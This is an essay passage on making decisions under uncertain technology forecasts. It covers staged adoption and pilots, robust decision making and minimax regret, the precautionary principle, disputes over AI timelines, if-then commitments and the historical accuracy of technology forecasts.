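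That conclusion depends on harm appearing quickly. If full use in the first period revealed the harm only half the time, the limit would fall from 39% to about 30%. If use revealed nothing before the second decision, the limit would fall back to 25%. The model gives little reason to rush a technology whose harm would take twenty years to notice.

### When nobody can withdraw the technology

If adoption is irreversible, the planner still learns whether the technology is harmful but cannot then abandon it. Full adoption therefore brings b − μd in both periods, and the limit is again 25%.

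Partial adoption can still be useful, because the planner can decide later about everyone who does not yet have the technology. If a share x adopts at first, and everyone else follows unless harm appears, the expected total is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of what the planner learns. It is zero when x is 0, because nobody learns anything, and when x is 1, because nobody is left to protect. The table gives the best first-period share for the same values of b, d and δ.

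| Probability of harm | Planner can withdraw it | Planner cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is irreversible, full use from the start is best only when the probability of harm is below about 15%, and some use is worthwhile only up to about 29%. (The draft's formula puts the upper limit at 33%, but the planner would lose on average at that probability.) The chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious. At a 20% probability of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology everywhere, while one who could learn would start with only some users. A slightly pessimistic planner becomes a little bolder. At 28%, they would try the technology on about 42% of users, but would reject it without the chance to learn.

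People need to learn by acting only when they can't find out enough beforehand. Gans calls evidence that doesn't require real use "lab learning". He thinks it works well for drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For instance, generative AI may demotivate pupils at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new ways to learn, in which case a short trial would find the harm and miss the benefit.

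### Limited releases

In Gans's model, the planner learns in proportion to use, so a trial on 1% of users has a 1% chance of revealing harm, which is a pessimistic assumption about small trials. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users teach more than later ones. In one setting of their model, a trial with 1% of the users needed to guarantee an answer has a 10% chance of producing one. A limited release is then better than either a full release or no release when the technology looks harmful on balance but might turn out to be worth having. They point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which the company designed to learn about risks before a wider release.

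Guerreiro and colleagues also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who believes that AI's risks are real but that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn." Their model supports some release, but not letting the developer decide how many people are exposed. A developer bears only part of the harm and tends to be more optimistic than everyone else, so it exposes too many people. They would have a regulator require a limited trial and use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They assume that the developer can withdraw the product. If it can't, testing has no value in their model, which is a stricter result than Gans's.

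Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and assume that nobody can reverse the spread of the technology. They recommend a cap on how far a firm may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A firm that privately learns bad news can go slower than the cap. They prove that this policy has the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm is learning or how far its interests differ from society's. The policy limits the damage from a firm's private optimism, but the regulator still needs a forecast, in the form of an initial probability of harm, to set the cap.

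### Piloting early and committing late

Firms face a related choice when they expect a useful technology to improve. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, waiting, and running a pilot. A firm that uses AI gains A × k × m per period, where A is the importance of the task, k is the firm's skill in using AI, and m is the quality of the AI available. Deployment costs I, which the firm can't recover. Nobody yet knows M, the quality of AI in the next period.

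A firm that waits will deploy later only if that is profitable, so waiting is worth

W = δE[max(AkM − I, 0)]

A pilot costs p and brings in nothing now, but it raises the firm's skill by ℓ. It is worth

P = −p + δE[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

The pilot is therefore better than waiting when the extra skill adds more than p to the expected value of the later decision. To be the best choice overall, it must also be better than deploying immediately. A firm that deploys now earns money straight away, but its system may capture only part of any later improvement in AI.

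In Tewari's illustration, the quality of AI is 1 today and averages 1.8 in the next period. With its present skill, the firm would profit from deploying later only if quality exceeded 2.5. A pilot raises the firm's skill by half, which lowers that threshold to about 1.67. If a system installed today would capture a fifth of the later improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117 after its cost of 0.12, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying now. The pilot would remain the best choice at any cost below about 0.22. But if the early system could capture four-fifths of the improvement, deploying now would be worth 0.358 and would be better than running a pilot.

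A firm that expects faster progress in AI can still be right not to buy much of it yet. If average quality in the next period is 2.4 instead of 1.8, the pilot's value rises to 0.726, while deploying a system that captures a fifth of the improvement is worth 0.016.

The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The pilot also produces a different kind of learning from Gans's trial. The firm learns how to use AI, by an amount the model assumes, but gets no evidence about whether AI will improve as forecast. The firm would be better prepared if the forecast came true and would have wasted 0.12 if it didn't. Tewari notes that real pilots can also show whether a use is viable, which would add to their value.

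He advises firms to decide in advance which result would make them deploy and which would make them give up. This is good advice for any experiment on a bold forecast, because without such a rule, supporters can always say that a disappointing pilot was too small and ask for another.

### The Wright brothers' theory of flight

Designing a useful experiment requires an idea of how the technology might work, and past data may not supply one. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that innovators often hold beliefs that go against the existing evidence, and use a causal theory to work out what new evidence to produce. They call this mismatch between beliefs and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry" and consider it essential to new knowledge.

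Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. In 1903 the scientist Samuel Langley failed in front of large audiences, nine weeks before Orville and Wilbur Wright succeeded. Felin and Holweg argue that no rational person who adjusted their beliefs to this evidence would have thought flight possible.

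The Wrights instead asked why each attempt had failed. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and studied how birds position their wings when they turn. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel where they could compare many wing shapes cheaply and without risking their lives. They found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high.

This is a good example of how a causal theory can turn a vague forecast into a series of cheap tests. It is less convincing as a case for believing against the evidence. Someone who gave powered flight a 5% chance could have built the same wind tunnel, because the tunnel cost little and the possible benefit was enormous. LeConte's evidence was also weaker than it looked, since we can infer little about machines with engines from a weight limit for animals that fly by muscle power.

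Felin and Holweg have a stronger point about motivation. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the time, declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had no faith in flight. A person can rationally spend years on something with a 5% chance of working, but few people do unless they think the chance is much higher. Flight's chance of success also depended on someone trying. A forecast based only on the results of earlier attempts would have missed the effect of a better method.

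### The inventors nobody remembers

Felin and Holweg admit they chose the example of the Wright brothers "opportunistically" and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or merely early. This is a serious problem for anyone using their argument to decide whom to back. Historians study the Wrights' letters because the aeroplane flew. People who spent their lives on machines that never worked left fewer records, and fewer readers look for those records.

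Suppose 1,000 inventors defy the evidence and ten of them are right. If the histories cover all ten but only five of the 990 failures, two-thirds of the inventors a reader learns about will have been right, compared with 1% of all 1,000. A backer has to count the failures as well as the successes, as with Denrell and Fang's economists.

Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight and ran experiments, so belief and effort alone do not predict who will succeed. How an inventor tests the idea is probably more informative. Lilienthal risked his life to learn how a wing behaved, while the Wrights could find out in an afternoon that a wing was bad and try another. A backer can look for quick, safe tests like the Wrights' before anyone knows whether the idea is right.

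### Many small bets

A funder who can't tell which contrarian is right may be able to support many of them. Suppose that each project costs 1 and has a 5% chance of returning 60. Any one project will probably fail, but its expected return is 3. If the funder backs fifty such projects and they succeed or fail independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, and one success pays for all fifty. The funder can expect 47 or 48 of the projects to fail, and those failures wouldn't mean that backing them was a mistake.

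The funder also learns whether 5% was a reasonable estimate. If the true chance is 0.5%, each project returns 0.3 on average and the plan loses money. Fifty failures in a row would be about ten times as likely at 0.5% as at 5%, so the funder would have good reason to stop. A funder who backs the projects in batches can find this out before spending all 50.

Backing only the projects that every expert likes can mean missing some that would succeed. In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, Felin and Sako cite a study of venture competitions in which disagreement among the judges was the best predictor of a start-up's eventual success. Such disagreement may mark ideas with a small chance of doing extremely well, which makes it much more useful to someone who can back fifty of them than to someone who can afford only one.

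Gans gives another reason to keep several lines of research going. If the leading design for a technology proves harmful, a regulator can replace it only if someone has developed an alternative. His example is nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor and may have crowded out safer and more efficient designs. On this argument, governments might fund designs that the market neglects, even though most will never be widely used.

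Putting all 50 into one project has the same expected return if the payoff scales with the investment, but a 95% chance of losing everything. The funder would also learn the result only after the money was spent. A portfolio works because each loss is limited, the funder can stop, and the successes do not all depend on the same thing. Fifty companies that all need AI to improve at a particular speed will fail together if it doesn't improve that fast, even though they may look like a portfolio.

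Most good research projects fail, but that does not justify a single project that nobody can undo, such as releasing a self-spreading organism or rebuilding a country's power grid around an untested reactor. Investors in a venture fund lose a known sum that they agreed to risk, whereas these projects could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and there may be no second project to make up for the losses.

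### Forecasts that change their own chances

Acting on a forecast or publishing it can make it more or less likely to come true. In the conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, gave the example of venture capital, where excitement about a product attracts money, which then helps the product win the market. She was worried that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, might influence events in the same way. By her account, one of its co-authors replied that they did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they would have that much influence.

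Money can decide which of two workable products succeeds, but it can't make an unworkable one work. When money does affect the outcome, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose investors will fund a technology only if a respected forecaster gives it at least a 50% chance of arriving. It has an 80% chance with their money and a 10% chance without it. Forecasts of 80% and 10% would then both be correct. A forecaster who always said 80% in such cases would be perfectly calibrated, as would one who always said 10%.

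The forecast of 80%, which gets the technology built, has a worse expected Brier score than the forecast of 10% (0.16 against 0.09, where lower is better). A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore forecast 10% and discourage the investors.

There may be no correct public forecast of a danger, because the forecast can change how people respond to it. Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening unless the government acts, that acting would cut the chance to 10%, and that the government will act only if the forecast is at least 50%. A forecast of 80% then makes the true chance 10%, while a forecast of 10% leaves it at 80%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes such self-defeating prophecies and points out that a correct forecast need not come with a good outcome. In this example, the forecast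 of 80% is wrong but far more useful than the forecast of 10%, because it prompts the government to act.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a prediction a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after publishing it. For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design scores that reward predictions very close to a fixed point, if the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes. In their simulations of a simple case, the errors were often larger than 5 to 10%.

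All this makes it harder to validate a forecast by waiting to see what happens. If a technology arrives after a forecast has attracted billions in investment, the forecaster may have understood the technology or may only have persuaded the investors. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been a false alarm or may have prompted people to prevent it. A forecaster can avoid some of the confusion by giving two probabilities, one for what will happen if people act and one for what will happen if they don't. But only one of those conditions will occur, so nobody can check the other probability directly.

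When there are many similar cases, researchers can test whether a warning prevented harm by comparing places that heeded it with otherwise similar places that ignored it. They can't make this comparison for a technology that the whole world adopts at once. In that case, people who say their warning prevented a disaster should at least be able to name who acted on it and explain how that action stopped the harm, because anyone whose prediction of disaster failed can say the same.

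## The case for plans that do not depend on the forecast

All four approaches so far need a probability. Even someone who waits for a signal or runs a trial has to know roughly how likely the technology is to judge whether the evidence is worth the time and money. But suppose the people who must make a decision together put the probability anywhere from 1% to 90%, and none can show that the others are wrong. They could keep arguing about the number, or look for a plan that does tolerably well whoever is right.

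### Deep uncertainty

In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators what life in the United States would be like in the 1990s. One correctly expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmission. Another thought three hours would be a long day's work. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) points out that nobody in 1893 could have known which commentators to believe.

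Lempert and his co-authors, who developed their methods at the research organisation RAND, call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results, how likely the possible futures are, or how good or bad each would be. The running example is much simpler, because only p is in doubt. In a real dispute about a new technology, people may also disagree about whether preparing would avert a loss of 60 or 6, and whether the technology's arrival would be a loss at all.

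Someone who follows expected value can still make a best guess and act on it. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe the worry that the best plan according to that guess may be disastrous according to other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a planner's best guess is 5%, so they do not prepare, but the evidence fits 50% just as well. At 50%, not preparing has an expected cost of 50, compared with 25 for preparing. A planner who guesses 10% and prepares can lose at most 5 by being wrong.

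### Worst cases and regret

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. This rule, now known as maximin, uses no probabilities. In the running example, preparing costs 45 at worst and not preparing costs 100, so the maximin choice is to prepare.

Savage, whose axioms support expected utility, introduced a different rule in 1951, called minimax regret, under which a person chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between how an option turns out in some future and how the best option would have turned out in the same future. Someone who prepares needlessly has a regret of 5. Someone who fails to prepare for a technology that arrives loses 100 instead of 45, a regret of 55.

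| | Worst cost | Regret if it arrives | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 45 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

Someone who follows minimax regret therefore prepares whether p is 90% or 1%. At 1%, the expected cost is 5.4 with preparation and 1 without it, so preparing loses 4.4 on average. But preparing ensures that their regret never exceeds 5, and the rule lets people who disagree completely about p agree on what to do.

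The average loss from following minimax regret grows when there are many forecasts. If a hundred unrelated technologies each have a 1% chance of arriving, preparing for all of them costs 500 and saves 60 on average. Minimax regret still favors preparing for all hundred, because the regret would be 500 if nothing arrived, compared with 5,500 for preparing for nothing if everything arrived. The rule ignores how likely each future is, even though it is almost impossible that all hundred technologies will arrive.

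In a case this simple, we can work out the probability at which expected value would lead to the same decisions as each rule. If preparing costs c and averts 60 in losses, the largest regret is c for preparing and 60 − c for not preparing. Minimax regret therefore leads to preparing whenever c is below 30, as expected value does when p is 50%. Maximin leads to preparing whenever c is below 60, as expected value does when the technology is certain to arrive. A follower of maximin would spend 59 to reduce the worst total cost from 100 to 99. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

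Savage offered minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who are unsure of the probabilities but sure that at least one option's largest possible regret is acceptably small. A regret of 5 may well be small enough. The case for the rule is much weaker if every option could lead to a very large regret.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose that preparing costs 25, and that the largest regret is 25 for preparing and 35 for not preparing, so someone following the rule prepares. Now add an investment that earns 20 if the technology never arrives but costs a total of 130 if it does. Its largest regret is 65, so nobody takes it. But the largest regret from preparing rises to 45, because someone who prepares needlessly pays 25 when they could have earned 20. The largest regret from not preparing is still 35, so the same person now doesn't prepare.

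Lempert and colleagues list further faults that Savage himself described. In a group, an opinion counts the same whether one person or a thousand hold it, and members can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to different futures. The rule can also be too sensitive to improbable disasters. Someone who used it with Pascal's mugger would hand over the wallet, because they would enormously regret refusing if the mugger really could pay. Leaving that future off the list would avoid this, but it requires judging that future too improbable to consider.

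### Testing a plan on many futures

Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and his colleagues developed, uses regret more flexibly. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer model to work out how it would perform under hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions. The regret of plan j in future f is

max over j′ of Performance(j′, f) − Performance(j, f)

where j′ runs through all the plans under consideration. A robust plan has a small regret in a wide range of futures, and under the different values that people bring to the decision. The analysts look for futures in which the plan does badly, try to improve it, and run the model again. The final plan may still fail in some futures, but the people choosing it know which ones and can decide whether to accept that.

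*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method. The agency's 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120. Costs were high when rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all in the same future.

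The agency then considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large. If it had, the agency would take corrective action. This reduced the failures to about 30, and adding more recycling and storage for dry years reduced them to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from being ready to change the plan. This works for water because a shortage develops over years and the agency can measure it.

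The agency chose the version with 25 failures and won support for it even from people who doubted climate change. Doubters did not have to accept a climate forecast to agree that the plan should cope with a dry future. In a later essay, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust between experts and the public, and that methods like the agency's can help repair it.

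The method can also expose a forecast that people have not noticed they are making. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Before Congress voted to renew the guarantee, RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities, including the size of those payments, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money over a wide range of assumptions.

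Planners can still use some probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of an economic model. It uses expected value for uncertain quantities within each version, and minimax regret between versions, because experts disagree on how likely each version is to be right. Allowing for disagreement between models in this way leads to faster cuts in emissions. The combination seems sensible because it uses whatever probabilities the evidence supports.

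### Whether counting futures is forecasting by another name

Failing in 25 futures out of 200, rather than 120, is a reason to choose a plan only if those 25 are not much more likely than the rest. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that anyone who compares plans by counting futures seems to treat the futures as equally probable, which is the kind of assumption deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

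Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible defence, in which analysts count the sets of probabilities under which a plan has an acceptable expected result, instead of counting futures. If the evidence does not single out one correct set, this count is not a probability that one of the sets is true. They are unsure how persuasive this defence is, and it does not help with counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

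The objection is weaker when one plan does better than another in nearly every future, because the weights given to those futures then hardly matter. When the plans fail in different futures, the objection is stronger, because the analyst's choice of futures can determine which plan ranks higher. Critics should then ask how the ranking changes when someone else chooses the futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad also use an analogy to voting to explain why a planner should look for a plan that is good enough in many cases rather than the plan that is best in the most cases. Suppose a carbon tax is best under 40% of the plausible sets of probabilities, and a tax combined with subsidies is best under the other 60%. If there are two slightly different versions of the subsidies, each may be best under only 30%, and the tax alone wins. Counting every plan that is good enough under each set avoids this,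 much as letting voters approve of several candidates avoids splitting the vote.

Robust decision making is largely unvalidated for long-term planning. Its decisions have consequences over decades, and Mogensen and Thorstad note that studies have so far looked at how people use the method and what they think of it. Prediction-based planning has often failed, but that does not show that robust decision making works better, so the case for it rests mostly on the reasoning behind it.

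### Weak and strong precaution

Laws and treaties often express a similar idea as a precautionary principle. In its weak form, the principle is that uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify failing to act. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Someone who decides by expected value can agree, since a 20% chance of a large loss is often worth acting on. The weak form does not settle how much to spend.

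The strong form of the precautionary principle requires precautions against any possible serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the precautions are expensive. In some versions, nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power may lead to more pollution from coal. Keeping a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but may leave others to die untreated. In the running example, the principle would forbid going unprepared, because the technology might arrive, and would also forbid preparing if the preparations might do serious harm. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the others.

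The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. Borrowing conditions from John Rawls, he recommends maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The possible outcomes must also be realistic. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires the principle to be consistent, so that a version that justifies a precaution does not also forbid it because of its side effects.

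These limits answer Sunstein's charge that the principle forbids everything, but they also make it apply less often. Suppose the loss of 100 in the example would ruin a firm and a loss of 45 would not. The firm gives up only 5 by preparing needlessly, so if the firm has no reliable probability, Gardiner's conditions fit well. They fit badly when a technology might also cure a disease, because people who have the disease care a great deal about the possible gain. Two groups may each think the other's preferred policy is the one with the unacceptable outcome, and the principle cannot settle which group is right.

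Applying a principle limited to measures that require little sacrifice still takes some idea of probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) considers proposals to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer, which usually call for such measures once the chance of suffering passes some threshold. McClelland objects that estimates of this chance are too uncertain for anyone to say with confidence which side of the threshold a system is on. Building only systems that are certainly not conscious doesn't avoid the problem, because people also disagree about which systems those are.

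He suggests asking whether the system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which researchers have a better chance of answering. If it doesn't, it can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious. In the same way, biologists can rule out colour experience in sharks that cannot distinguish colours, without knowing whether sharks are conscious. This won't work for every disputed forecast, but it is worth checking whether a decision depends on the question people cannot settle.

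### Justifying a policy to people who reject the forecast

A government has a further reason to look for policies that do not depend on a disputed forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, unlike someone who publishes horse-racing odds, which anyone can ignore. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company that uses a forecast for its own plans does not limit people's freedom in this way.

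Their example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from these models would bear much of the burden of guarding against a future danger that many of them consider speculative. Even if a government were right that there is a 5% chance of the danger, it could still have no explanation that those people could reasonably be expected to accept.

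But a government that permits a dangerous activity also exposes people to a risk based on a belief they may reject. A citizen who puts the danger at 5% can reasonably ask why others may impose it on her. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state needs a stronger justification for using force than for leaving people alone. Many liberals would agree, though most also expect the state to stop people from endangering their neighbours. The principle is therefore a better argument for demanding reasons than for presuming that the danger is small.

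Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible." Better security at AI companies might qualify, since it also protects against ordinary theft. People who reject the forecast entirely could support such a policy for its other benefits.

The reader who questioned their confidence about restrictions also asked whether policies should be helpful on balance if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because a government that judged policies only by their value when the risk is negligible would be acting as if p were 0. That is the opposite of the mistake made by a follower of maximin, who acts as if p were 100%.

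Suppose a security measure saves 1 if the technology in the running example never arrives and 11 if it does. Everyone should support it. But if its savings simply add to those from preparing, adopting it doesn't settle the dispute over whether to prepare. A government would still regret 5 if it prepared needlessly and 55 if it failed to prepare and the technology arrived.

A policy can also help if a risk is low but do harm if the risk is high. Publishing a powerful tool for finding software flaws might help defenders on balance if few people would misuse it, but be a disaster if many would. Narayanan and Kapoor require policies to suit a range of risk estimates, which should rule out policies like this one, but only if the range includes the high estimates they distrust.

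### When short and long timelines call for different plans

In 2025 a similar disagreement arose over *AI 2027* and what individuals should do about it. The scenario came with a model of when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, examined the model and found much of it poorly justified. The forecasters had given about 40% of their weight to a curve on which the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an infinite number of doublings takes only

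4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The task length therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. Titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the past data. They imply that such an AI coder could arrive in less than a year, or never.

The forecasters acknowledged some mistakes and offered titotal a $500 reward, but maintained that 2027 was a serious possibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, later moved his forecast of artificial general intelligence from about 2027 to about 2030. Titotal was most concerned that people were basing life decisions on a weak model. He advised them to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if the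 forecast was mistaken.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, largely agreed with this advice but thought it hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely different timelines are. A writer who works on AI governance went further and argued that robust plans may not exist in that field. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise. A person who splits their effort between these approaches may do both badly.

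The table gives invented values for three career plans, with higher numbers better.

| | AGI comes soon | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for soon | 10 | 2 |
| Plan for late | 1 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

The compromise has the smallest maximum regret, at 6, compared with 8 for planning for soon and 9 for planning for late, so someone using minimax regret would choose it. But it doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability. Even at about 47%, where the two specialised plans are equally good, each is worth about 5.8, more than the compromise. In this case, a person does need a rough probability to choose well.

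A group can do better than the compromise in both cases by dividing the work. If half its members plan for AGI to come soon and half for it to come late, they average 5.5 if it comes soon and 6 if it comes late. So a whole field may have a robust plan even when the individuals in it do not. A funder can arrange this by supporting both kinds of work, while each person specialises.

The governance writer also defended people who had saved less or put off having children because of short timelines, calling these reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage. That is close to titotal's standard of avoiding actions that could go badly wrong, and the two disagree more about which choices meet the standard than about the standard itself. Most people can rebuild their savings, but a delay of several years can leave some people unable to have children.

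### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a particular thing happens. The water agency's plan worked this way, with checks every five years and corrective action if the gap grew too large. Several AI companies have similarly promised to strengthen their safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. People who disagree about when, or whether, a model will show that capability can still agree on what to do if one does.

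In the running example, suppose a government promises to prepare if a perfect signal appears, and preparing at that point averts 50 instead of 60. The table gives the expected gain over never preparing, according to someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 90%.

| | At p = 1% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | −4.4 | 49 |
| Prepare if the signal appears | 0.45 | 40.5 |

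Both people would rather make the commitment than do nothing. The believer would rather prepare now, but may accept the commitment if the sceptic would otherwise block any action. The sceptic will agree only if monitoring costs less than 0.45. The government's largest possible regret is 10, which occurs if the technology arrives and the government prepares late.

This is only a partial answer, because it relies on the signal. If the technology can arrive without one, the largest regret is again 55, the same as for someone who never planned to prepare. The commitment also needs a trigger that people can recognise and a response that still works when the trigger occurs. Those who made the commitment have to keep it, and a company may be tempted to reinterpret the trigger if acting on it would mean falling behind a competitor.

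In their April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues are cautious about triggers for automatic responses. AI systems had already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, without a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people dispute its importance when a system crosses it. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

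Governments had mostly not promised to do anything when AI passed those tests, so the history of the tests is weaker evidence against binding commitments than it may seem. A trigger for reassessment is more flexible than a binding commitment, but it lets people who oppose action ask for another assessment. A reasonable middle course is to commit in advance to small, reversible steps, such as an inspection or a short delay, and leave larger ones for the reassessment.

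The report, which language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, sets out four principles for decisions about AGI. Planners should treat the move towards earlier forecasts as a real signal, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They should not wait for experts to agree, since the disagreement may last until events settle it. They should prioritize investments that are useful in many futures, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. They should also time each response to suit the problem it addresses. Security measures should follow demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, without waiting for widespread use, while help for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs, provided that governments build the means of delivering it beforehand.

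Sarma and colleagues also recommend continuous support for AI research and computing infrastructure, whatever planners believe about timelines. This looks less robust than their other recommendations because it still depends heavily on a forecast of what AGI will do. The support would be valuable across many possible arrival dates, but if the technology is dangerous, it could make the danger arrive sooner.

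They acknowledge that some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that many of the recommended preparations would not be ready by then. They therefore advise starting at once with whatever can be done quickly. A programme that takes ten years to train inspectors is no help if the technology arrives in three, so even planners who take no view on the date need to ask how soon each measure would take effect.

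## How accurate bold technology forecasts have been

People could use the record of earlier forecasts to estimate the probability they need for an expected-value calculation, or to decide how much to discount a bold forecast. Researchers have checked thousands of earlier forecasts but disagree about how good the record is, partly because they chose and scored the forecasts differently.

### Political experts

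The best-designed of the older studies was about politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a random guess there would be right a third of the time, so Tetlock could measure how much better than guessing the experts were. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts were less accurate than a simple rule that the recent past would continue, and much less accurate than more sophisticated statistical models.

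The experts who did best, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many kinds of information and changed their minds when events surprised them. He used the term "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything. According to a Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of one of his talks, experts who made correct far-fetched predictions also made a great many wrong ones, much as Denrell and Fang found among economists.

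These results may not apply to technology forecasts. Most of the forecasts in the 2005 book were for one to five years ahead. The cost and performance of many technologies also change fairly steadily, whereas forecasters have no such trend for predicting which party will win the election after next.

### Technology forecasts from the last century

In 2012, the engineer Carie Mullins led a study for the US Defense Department on technology forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that her team found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. The team left out forecasts that were too vague to check, so the results apply only to specific ones. In an earlier and smaller part of the same work, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would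 happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The study used 16 of the documents that Open Philanthropy chose, published between 1964 and 2000. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) reports that 761 forecasts were specific enough to assess and that the researchers could verify the outcomes of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

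By this measure, 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The table gives the results for the main methods and for two of the subjects.

| | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Technology, all methods | 128 | 37% |
| The economy, all methods | 91 | 18% |

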